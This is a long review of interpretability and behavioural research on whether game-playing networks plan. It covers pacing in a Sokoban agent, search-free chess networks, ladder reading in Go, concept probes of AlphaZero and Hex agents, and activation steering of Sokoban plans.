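An ideal agent would never pace. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proves this for a general model in which an agent can act on its environment or take a "thought action", which changes only its internal state and earns no reward. Suppose the best policy took k thought actions before acting. With a discount of γ per step, the value of its current situation would be γᵏ times the value of the situation in which it acts. It could do better by taking that action immediately, so it can't be the best policy.

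The proof assumes that the network can find the right action without extra thinking time. The DRC has only nine layers of computation to find its first move, which may not be enough on a difficult level. Pacing is therefore a sign of the network's limits as well as its ability to use more time.

### Why forced thinking became less useful on medium levels

Forced thinking became less helpful on medium levels during training, and Taufeeque and colleagues speculated that the network may have learned to take extra time on its own by pacing. An agent that already paces where it needs to would gain less from an imposed pause. On hard levels, a few steps of pacing may not be enough, so forced thinking would stay useful.

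This would add to the simpler explanation that the agent had fewer failures left to correct. It also implies that the agent should pace more often on medium levels as the benefit of forced thinking declines. Counting cycles at successive points in training would test this from behaviour alone.

An agent that paces should still get some benefit from forced thinking steps, because they carry no penalty, whereas every step of a cycle does. On some levels, extra time would improve the agent's chances too little to justify the penalty for pacing, but forced thinking would still help.

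In the revised paper, the team go further and say that pacing probably explains the 2019 result that forced thinking improves performance. It would explain how a network could benefit from thinking steps when it never had any in training. By pacing, the agent would have given itself several similar steps, in which the boxes stay still and the network can keep computing, and training would have rewarded it for using them well.

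But ordinary play also provides such conditions, because the boxes stay still while the agent walks towards the first one. Even without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. The network could have learned to use extra time during those walks, even if it never paced.

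## Chess and Go networks play strongly without search

The policy networks inside chess and Go programs offer fewer behaviours to study than the Sokoban agent. They choose each move in a single pass and keep no memory between moves, so they can't pace as it does. People suspected them of planning mainly because they play well with the search switched off. In a post about his work with colleagues, Erik Jenner recalled that before the project began he was "pretty convinced" that a network as strong as Leela's "had to do something search-like".

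### How well they play

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead corresponds to about 76% of the available points. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are not directly comparable.

Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess for Leela's policy network, using one forward pass per move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same Leela model as a bot on Lichess, it reached only 2306 in bullet, the fastest games, 2237 in rapid and 2099 in blitz. A change of opponents can produce a gap even this large, 300 to 500 points.

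It did for the best-known chess network without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters at Google DeepMind. They first released the paper as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The network takes a position s and a move a, and returns probabilities p_k for 128 bands of winning chance with values z_k. The agent plays the move with the highest

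Q(s,a) = Σ_k p_k(s,a) · z_k

Choosing a move takes one network pass per legal move, or about 30 in a typical position. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. To explain the gap, the team suggested that humans resign lost games while bots play on, that ratings in the two player pools are poorly matched, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

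The researchers also let Stockfish choose among the agent's top five moves when all five scored above 99%. Stockfish's forced mates all counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's scores did not favour quick mates over slow ones, and the agent could switch between winning plans without completing any.

They also ran a tournament between their networks and other programs, with and without search.

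| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | Rates each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | Rates the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full engine | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | Rates the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
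| AlphaZero, full engine | MCTS, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Jenner and colleagues describe Leela's policy network as "at least as strong" as the DeepMind model, citing a comparison that the Leela team published in February 2024. The two were level in this tournament's games, although Leela used one pass per move and solved fewer puzzles. The Leela network in the tournament is probably the one that Jenner and colleagues studied. Ruoss and colleagues call it a convolutional network named T82, but Sandmann and colleagues identify a T82 model with the same dimensions as Jenner's transformer.

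Search still adds a lot of strength. The full Leela engine is rated 566 Elo points above its policy network, so it should score about 96% against the network.

### Search-free chess in 2025 and 2026

*Chessformer* gives the newest Leela network a rating of 2374 when it plays from its policy alone and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move, with the DeepMind network's rating fixed at 2299 for comparison. Choosing a move from the policy takes about 1/56 of the computation that the DeepMind agent needs.

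*CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess network that follows written instructions about style, rates the DeepMind models against Stockfish instead. The 270-million-parameter model gets 2505 and the 136-million one 2584, the reverse of their order in the original tournament. The comparison also includes ChessLFM, a network whose rating rises by about 310 points when it searches three moves deep, though each move then takes 30 times as long. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and the full Leela engine 3444 on a public list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), but that list uses its own scale.

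Papers on these networks often use the word "grandmaster", as Lin and colleagues do in their title. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because the ratings come from online blitz and engine tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Besides the online blitz games, the only record against a human they found is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. They use the more cautious term "master strength", which seems fair.

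### Why strong play reveals little about the mechanism

Leela's policy network learned to match the choices of MCTS. If π(a) is the share of visits that a move a received, training adjusts the network's probabilities p(a) to reduce

−Σ_a π(a) · log p(a)

This quantity is lowest when p equals π, so training pushes the network towards the moves a search would choose, whatever computation it uses to find them. For example, search programs often play sacrifices that gain an advantage three moves later. A network that imitates them well should do the same, whether it works out the later moves or has learned which sacrifices tend to succeed. The same ambiguity applies to the DeepMind network, which learned from Stockfish. The Sokoban agent did not learn from a search program, so signs of planning in its play are more informative.

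The Sokoban researchers could also change the amount of computation while keeping the weights and the board fixed. A feedforward network such as Leela's doesn't allow this, because a second pass on the same position gives the same answer. The closest substitute is to train separate networks of different depths. Ruoss and colleagues did this with small networks that had the same number of parameters, and noted that extra layers might let a transformer perform more steps of an iterative calculation.

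| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Networks with at least eight layers did much better than shallower ones, but adding more layers beyond that helped little. Networks that used extra layers to look further ahead might have kept improving. However, the deeper networks were also narrower, and each network learned its own weights, so this is a much less controlled test than adding thinking steps.

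Jenner suspected that a network couldn't imitate search this well without doing something similar. Ruoss and colleagues argued against memorisation by noting that only 1.33% of their puzzle positions appeared in the training data, compared with about 15% of their ordinary test positions, mostly from early in the game. This rules out a table of whole positions, but not a large store of rules about parts of positions, such as "a knight here attacks both king and queen", which could apply to boards outside the training data. Ruoss and colleagues wrote that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and attributed its puzzle results to good estimates of each move's value.

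*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), by contrast, treats similar play, in this case success on difficult puzzles, as evidence of "long-term planning" in its network, DiffuSearch.

Puzzle scores and ratings measure different skills. Miłosz and colleagues trained the newest Leela network further on puzzles alone, which raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 points. They also tried about 2,000 steps of self-play without search, so that the network learned from game results instead of a search program's choices. The best version gained only about 17 rating points. The network had first been trained to imitate search, so even a large gain would not have shown that reward alone can produce look-ahead in chess.

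### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation is look-ahead within the forward pass. The other is a large store of pattern rules that link features of the current board to good moves. They make different predictions about tactical positions unlike those in training:

- With look-ahead, the network should cope with a strange arrangement of pieces as long as each piece moves normally. It should do worse as the winning line gets longer, because it has a fixed number of layers.
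- With pattern rules, accuracy should depend on how closely the position resembles the training games. A small change that refutes a combination but leaves its usual shape intact should often mislead the network.

Jenner and colleagues later based their tests of network internals on small changes of that kind. The published behavioural tests mostly vary how long the solution is or how unusual the board is.

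Miłosz and colleagues measured how the length of a forced mate affects the newest Leela network's accuracy. The network had to choose a move that kept the mate at every turn. Longer mates give it more chances to go wrong, so the last column divides each result by the result for mates one move shorter. This estimates accuracy on the first move alone, assuming the rest of the puzzle is about as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter.

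| Moves to mate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The first move itself gets harder to find as the mate gets longer. Look-ahead of limited depth would produce this decline, but a store of rules would probably produce a similar one, because longer mates also tend to involve more pieces and less familiar patterns.

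The network can also miss a mate in one. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, it gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. A program that always looked one move ahead would not prefer the capture. Still, a wrong move doesn't prove that look-ahead was absent, because Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela sometimes computes the right move and then discards it.

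The most direct evidence on unusual positions comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, or with two bishops on the same colour of square. The network then solved 54.7% of puzzles with these features, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. We would expect such a small drop if the network looked ahead, but many tactics involve only a few squares, so a local rule could also still work with an extra queen elsewhere on the board.

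In positions from ordinary games that had extra pieces, the network matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, down from 56% on normal test positions. Part of this drop may be harmless, since a player with three queens usually has many ways to win. On boards the team composed with up to 15 knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested their network on whole games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank but keeps nearly all the other rules of chess. The network came third of six in a tournament of ordinary chess, behind two weakened versions of Stockfish, and fifth against the same opponents in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so the network's relative decline suggests that it relies on familiar arrangements. Against the mostly uncontrolled mix of humans and bots on Lichess,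 its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The team suggested that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, take the stronger view that the DeepMind network depends on memorised patterns. They write that it falls towards amateur level in Chess960, but they give no rating for it. In their own experiments, probes for ideas such as control of the centre were 10 to 20% less accurate on Chess960 positions. This shows that the probes transfer poorly, but it doesn't show how the network finds tactics. A network with look-ahead would also need to judge the positions at the end of each line, and it would have learned to do that from ordinary chess, so some decline in Chess960 is compatible with both look-ahead and memorised patterns.

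### Ladders in Go

Ladders are a natural test in Go because the evidence relevant to a move can lie far from it. In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves a group of stones with a single free adjacent point, so that it is one move from capture. The defender extends the group, and the attacker blocks it again from the other side. This repeats in a staircase across the board until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it. If another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The Go player xela writes in *How LZ reads out ladders* that a ladder can last up to about 60 moves. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the first of those moves is good.

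Human beginners learn ladders early. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, calls it surprising that the program understood them only much later in training. This suggests that ladders were hard to learn, but AlphaGo Zero combined a network with search, so we can't infer from this how the network alone handled them.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du studied the network of Leela Zero without search. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero and a different system from Leela Chess Zero. Its largest network is convolutional, with 40 blocks and 47 million parameters. Many Go programs, including the original AlphaGo and KataGo, use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero has to learn them from the board.

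Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so it took account of a distant stone without external search. But it judged ladders much less well when they started out shorter or longer than those in the test set. Du's explanation for the longer ladders is that players rarely play ladders out, so long ones seldom appear in training games. A general procedure for following ladders should depend less on how common they are in training, so this is evidence that the network relies on learned patterns.

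The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Du copied activations from positions with a breaker into the matching positions without one. Each block has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers, and copying a single channel across the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the breaker's full effect on the ladder move. Information can travel only two points per block, and in Du's example it needed at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder, so the network registered the breaker about as early as it could.

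That channel stayed almost unchanged when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. It seems to respond to a stone lying in a certain diagonal direction, and later blocks combine this with other information about whether a ladder exists. For a simple ladder, checking the diagonal gives the same answer as playing out dozens of moves, so a response that looks like reading a long sequence can come largely from a shortcut. Du did not work out how the channel forms or trace the rest of the computation, so some look-ahead could still occur elsewhere.

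Go networks also fail on some unfamiliar positions. In a comment on Du's post, an expert player points to positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The commenter thinks such networks have learned many overlapping rules of thumb for counting a group's free points, which almost always work but fail in rare cases. An attack on KataGo also exploits its failure to save a large ring-shaped group, and the attack partly works against Leela Zero. Du's explanation is that the program misjudges the group's free points, while the commenter suspects that it miscounts the group's *eyes*, enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture once it has two.

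## What concept probing of AlphaZero did and did not show

The ladder results in Go suggest that good play may depend on knowledge of patterns as much as on looking ahead. McGrath and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021, with a shorter journal version in 2022), the first large study of a chess network's internals. They examined the network without its search and tested which human chess concepts they could read from its activations.

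### Turning a chess concept into a number

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The "bishop pair" concept, for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the mobility of the pieces, vary continuously. The team took many of its concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

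They calculated each concept's value in positions from 100,000 human games and ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network. The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. For a concept with value c_n in position n and activations z_n, the team fitted a linear probe by choosing weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ_n (w·z_n + b − c_n)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

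The first part is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, which forces the probe to use only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output was a probability. The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept, at every block and at many points in training, so they could trace when and where in the network each concept became readable.

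They scored the probes on 30,000 positions held back from training. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average or, for yes-or-no concepts, guessing at random. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network.

### Overall score, material and mate threats

One of the most complicated concepts was Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. The probe's score for this concept was very low early in training, but after 64,000 of the network's million training steps, it exceeded 0.75 when the probe was applied after ten blocks. The network was trained without human games or Stockfish's evaluations.

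After about 100,000 steps, the probes predicted material, Stockfish's assessment of the pieces each side has, less well from the later blocks. Chess analysts had already concluded from AlphaZero's games that it valued material differently from Stockfish, and the team took the drop as evidence of the same difference inside the network. They also suggested that, more generally, such drops may occur because the network uses the information in early blocks and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

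The concept closest to planning was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. The probe for this concept became more accurate all the way through the network, and the 2021 version concludes that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead". The journal version says more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded". The caution seems right, because a mate threat is what the opponent could do if the player to move passed, so it need not be part of any line the network predicts. The network could also detect the threat from the attacked squares around the king without representing a particular mating move.

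The probe's mistakes gave a second hint. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe for the overall score rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. McGrath and colleagues attributed this to a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish searches further during a series of captures, so its evaluation of a single position can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. This is a good reason for the network to register immediate captures, but doing so doesn't require it to calculate a longer line of play.

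### Opening choices and Kramnik's assessment

The researchers also studied how the network's opening moves changed during training. At first it spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, an uncertainty of about 4.32 bits (log₂ 20). After a million steps, the average across training runs was 2.86 bits. Human first moves instead became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits in recorded games before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, as players moved beyond their early preference for advancing the king's pawn.

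Most of the network's basic opening knowledge appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Over that period, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. The details varied between training runs. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four trained networks strongly preferred a knight move and the other two a pawn move, although human experts consider the moves about equally good.

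Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, assessed games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training.

| Versions | Result for the later version | Main improvement Kramnik saw |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | Won all 100 games | Judging material |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | King safety in unbalanced positions |
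| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | 52 wins, 8 losses | Judging which attacks will succeed |

The paper lists 20 draws for the last pairing, but the results then add up to only 80 of the 100 games, so 20 may be a misprint for 40.

Kramnik gave his assessment before he saw the other results, which makes their agreement more informative. When the team used Stockfish's concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win, material became important first. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from about step 32,000 of training onward. Many probes began to improve rapidly around then, in the same period that the network's opening moves changed. The researchers suggested that the network had acquired the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. That is plausible, but a network that is improving quickly changes in many ways at once, so the shared timing doesn't show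 that any one concept caused a change in its moves.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. The team's explanation is that as the network learns to dismiss bad moves, the same amount of search can follow the remaining moves further. The complete engine could therefore get better at long-range play without its network looking any further ahead.

### The team's warnings about probes

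McGrath and colleagues stressed that their probes measure correlation. A probe may detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a probe for mate threats could partly respond to an exposed king. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this, because exposed kings and mate threats tend to occur together in new positions too.

Low probe scores are also ambiguous, because the network may represent a concept in a way the probe doesn't capture. It might mark a possible queen capture on whichever square the queen occupies, and a probe restricted to a few activations would miss some of those squares. The network may also represent every threat but weigh them differently from Stockfish, which could lower the score for "threats".

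An intervention could test whether the network uses a concept, but the team explained that one is hard to design. Chess concepts are entangled, so changing the board to remove one often introduces another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could instead alter the activations directly, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play and make its output meaningless.

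### Finding concepts in the lines that search prefers

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They used the search program as well as the network, and represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations. Their method has three steps:

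1. Run MCTS from a position, and take the line it prefers and another that it considers worse.
2. Feed each position along both lines into the network, and record the activations z⁺_t and z⁻_t after t moves.
3. Find the v with the smallest total weight, ‖v‖₁, that satisfies v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t.

The resulting direction, v, is at least as strongly present at every step of the better line as it is in the worse one. For concepts that a good line avoids, such as leaving a piece vulnerable, the team reversed the inequality. They also used worse lines that branched off at later moves, to make v less likely to reflect a quirk of a single comparison.

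Most directions found in this way were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. To test *teachability*, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student to match the final network on some of those positions and tested it on others. These students improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

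The *novelty* filter kept a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main patterns in activations from AlphaZero's games than from those in activations from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. A high novelty score shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games, but it can't establish that no human player knows the idea. The researchers acknowledged that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

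The researchers also ran one causal test. They used concept vectors for known strategic themes to push the network's activations towards a theme, then checked its moves on puzzles about that theme. This could increase the number of puzzles it solved, and vectors that captured their theme more accurately helped more. The network's choice of move can therefore depend on such directions in its activations. But a theme such as occupying a vacant square is a general idea, and the test did not show that the network had worked out the moves that would follow.

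### How four grandmasters did on the puzzles

The team then tested whether people could learn the new concepts. The participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the team reported their results without names. Each participant tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

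| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the last result as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points it reports fits 7 out of 16. In total, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

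The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, however, the changes listed in their paper give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report, though it probably isn't just chance.

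The cause of the improvement is less clear. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers mention this possibility and differences in difficulty between puzzles, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

### Search, play and representation in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared representation with behaviour more directly, using Hex-playing agents built on AlphaZero's method. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A basic pattern is the *bridge*, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them and filling either cell connects them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

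The researchers studied nine such patterns on a 9×9 board at 21 points in training. They trained probes to detect each pattern, then subtracted from their accuracy that of probes trained on boards with scrambled cells. For the behavioural tests, they built boards on which the agent could win only by completing the pattern correctly. For two patterns that mark useless moves, the agent instead had to avoid those moves. They tested the agent with search and with its policy network alone.

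The agent with search began to pass the tests before the policy network did. Behaviour also started to improve, defined as a 5% rise over the starting value, before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search. By the end of training the agent used all seven helpful patterns to win, but it still played a useless move in about a quarter of the tests for them.

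This order makes sense given how the network learns, but the search may pass these tests without a concept. When one reply wins and the others lose, the search can find the winning reply by trying out moves. The researchers noted that an agent could also pass by blocking any chain that is about to win, whatever pattern the chain contains. They did not test whether the agent played worse when its network failed to represent a pattern, so the link between the probe results and its play remains a correlation.

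### Why a represented concept is not a represented plan

A bridge in Hex or an unsafe king in chess is a feature of the current position. A network could represent such features accurately and use them to choose good moves without representing any move it will make later. The Hex study distinguishes short-term from long-term concepts and links the long-term ones to "long-term planning", but these are patterns that aren't yet connected to the player's edges, not sequences of moves.

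Linear probes can target future moves as well as features of the current board. The best move two turns from now is a function of the current position, so it would count as a concept under McGrath and colleagues' definition. They chose other targets, but Bush and colleagues later trained their Sokoban probes to predict the agent's future pushes.

Schut and colleagues studied sequences of moves, which they called plans, but the sequences came from MCTS. In one of their puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king. This makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. MCTS found this line by playing out the moves, and the team gave the network each position in the line separately. When the network received the position with the sacrifice, MCTS had already made the earlier moves.

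To show that the network itself computes such a line, researchers would have to switch off the search, find the sacrifice represented in the network's activations before the bishop moves, and show that this representation affects the choice of the bishop move. Jenner and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in Leela. The AlphaZero and Hex studies do not provide it.

### How well AlphaZero fits the pattern of behaviour first

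AlphaZero's chess knowledge fits the pattern fairly well. Analysts had inferred its unusual valuation of material from its games before McGrath and colleagues found a corresponding difference in the network, though the drop in the later blocks has other possible causes. Kramnik's account of how its play developed also matched the order in which concepts began to influence its evaluations.

AlphaZero chooses its moves using both its network and a search, so signs of planning in its games may not come from the network alone. The probes for mate threats give some evidence that the network looks one move ahead, but these studies did not test for anything longer. Researchers have since found look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which makes it more plausible in AlphaZero's, although AlphaZero's network is weaker and has a different design.

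## Plans read from the Sokoban agent's activations

McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero to detect features of the current position. Bush and colleagues trained theirs to predict where the Sokoban player would walk and where it would push the boxes. If the DRC's activations held this information in advance, and changing it changed the route, the network would have something close to the plan that Guez and colleagues had inferred from its behaviour.

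### Two directions for every square

Bush and colleagues probed for two properties of each square. The *box push direction* is the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, and the *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the player will next enter it. Either can also be "never". These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended. They also change during play, because once a box has left a square, the box push direction refers to the next box to leave it.

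The values, drawn as arrows, form a map of routes across the board. The map is not quite a full sequence of actions because, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, the box arrows don't give the order in which the player will move the boxes or its walk from one box to the next. Bush and colleagues also tried to read the sequence directly, with probes that used a whole layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network apparently represents where things will go and works out each action from that when the action is due.

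### Why one square's activations are enough

The probes for a single square (1×1 probes) have only 160 weights, which is 32 activations times five possible answers. The team trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, all on unfiltered levels. Most squares never see a box, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's predictions that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases it finds):

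F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated the score for each of the five answers and averaged the results. The table gives these averages on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the separate scores in the paper. The 3×3 probes also read the eight surrounding squares.

| Input to the probe | Agent direction, 1×1 | Agent direction, 3×3 | Box direction, 1×1 | Box direction, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 23 | 46 | 25 | 52 |
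| Layer 1 | 80 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Layer 2 | 86 | 89 | 93 | 95 |
| Layer 3 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 94 |

A 1×1 probe on the raw board receives only the contents of that square, and for boxes it never predicted up, down or left. Widening the input to a 3×3 patch doubles its score. The probes on the network's activations gain much less from the wider patch, especially in layer 2, so most of the information about a square is in that square's own activations. This makes interventions easier because researchers can edit the plan one square at a time.

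The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat because the baseline uses only one square or nine, while the activations at each square have drawn on the whole board by the time the network acts. The comparison does show that the probe doesn't work out the routes itself, since 160 weights applied to a single square could hardly do that.

### A route that forms, fails and changes

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick to watch the arrows change. In one hand-made level, a short corridor leads from the upper-left box towards the central target. After the first tick, the arrows decoded from layer 2 run straight down this corridor. The route can't work, because the box would block it. The player could not get to the left of the box to push it to the target, and could no longer reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the arrows in the corridor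 disappear and a longer route that avoids it replaces them. This happens within the first two steps of the level.

The team took such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. But the probe shows only that one route replaced another. The network may have predicted the blockage, or it may have learned to favour routes that avoid narrow entrances.

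The researchers also changed the walls during an episode. When they blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the longer route in the other two. A planner that kept comparing alternatives should have switched every time. The team guesses that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. The network seems to repair broken routes more reliably than it improves working ones, but it is hard to conclude more from so few examples, which were chosen to illustrate a point.

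Taufeeque and colleagues also saw their network replace one box route with another, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. They could read the expected reward for the whole level from the activations, but not a separate value for each route.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels of each of two types by reflecting and rotating 25 designs. In the agent-route levels, the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the box-route levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

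Each probe has a vector w_k for every possible answer k. The team added this vector to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

They repeated the "never" vectors on the short route at every step, but stopped repeating the direction on the first square of the long route once the player had entered that square or pushed the box off it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

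| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often on the agent routes. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at layer 3, so some must have worked much of the time. These levels offer only one alternative to the short path, so any large disturbance along that path may be enough to make the agent take the other route. The box routes at layer 3 give the clearest contrast, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

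When the team left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, the success rate fell, and it fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. Steering the agent evidently depends a good deal on closing the short path, whereas adding a direction is more often enough to start a new box route. In the examples the team shows, the decoded plan followed the long route even though the team had added a direction only to its first square, which suggests that the network built the rest of the route from that square.

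### The same test on ordinary hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues, who were working on the same question at the same time, objected that this test used toy levels. They ran their own probes and interventions on the hard Boxoban levels, which an agent can't solve by greedily pushing each box to the nearest target. Bush and colleagues used toy levels only for their interventions and scored their probes on ordinary unfiltered levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues are mistaken when they say the probes were also evaluated on toy levels.

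The probes read 192 numbers per square, taken from all three layers, and skip the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4. It also predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than a typical solution to an unfiltered level. The two results are compatible if the 90% figure counts only moves that happened, because F1 also penalises predictions of moves that never happened.

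For the causal test, the team changed the activations at one square and checked whether the agent's next action changed to match. For the "best case", they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)³, the chance that at least one of three independent tries would succeed if each succeeded at the average rate p.

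| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best case | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

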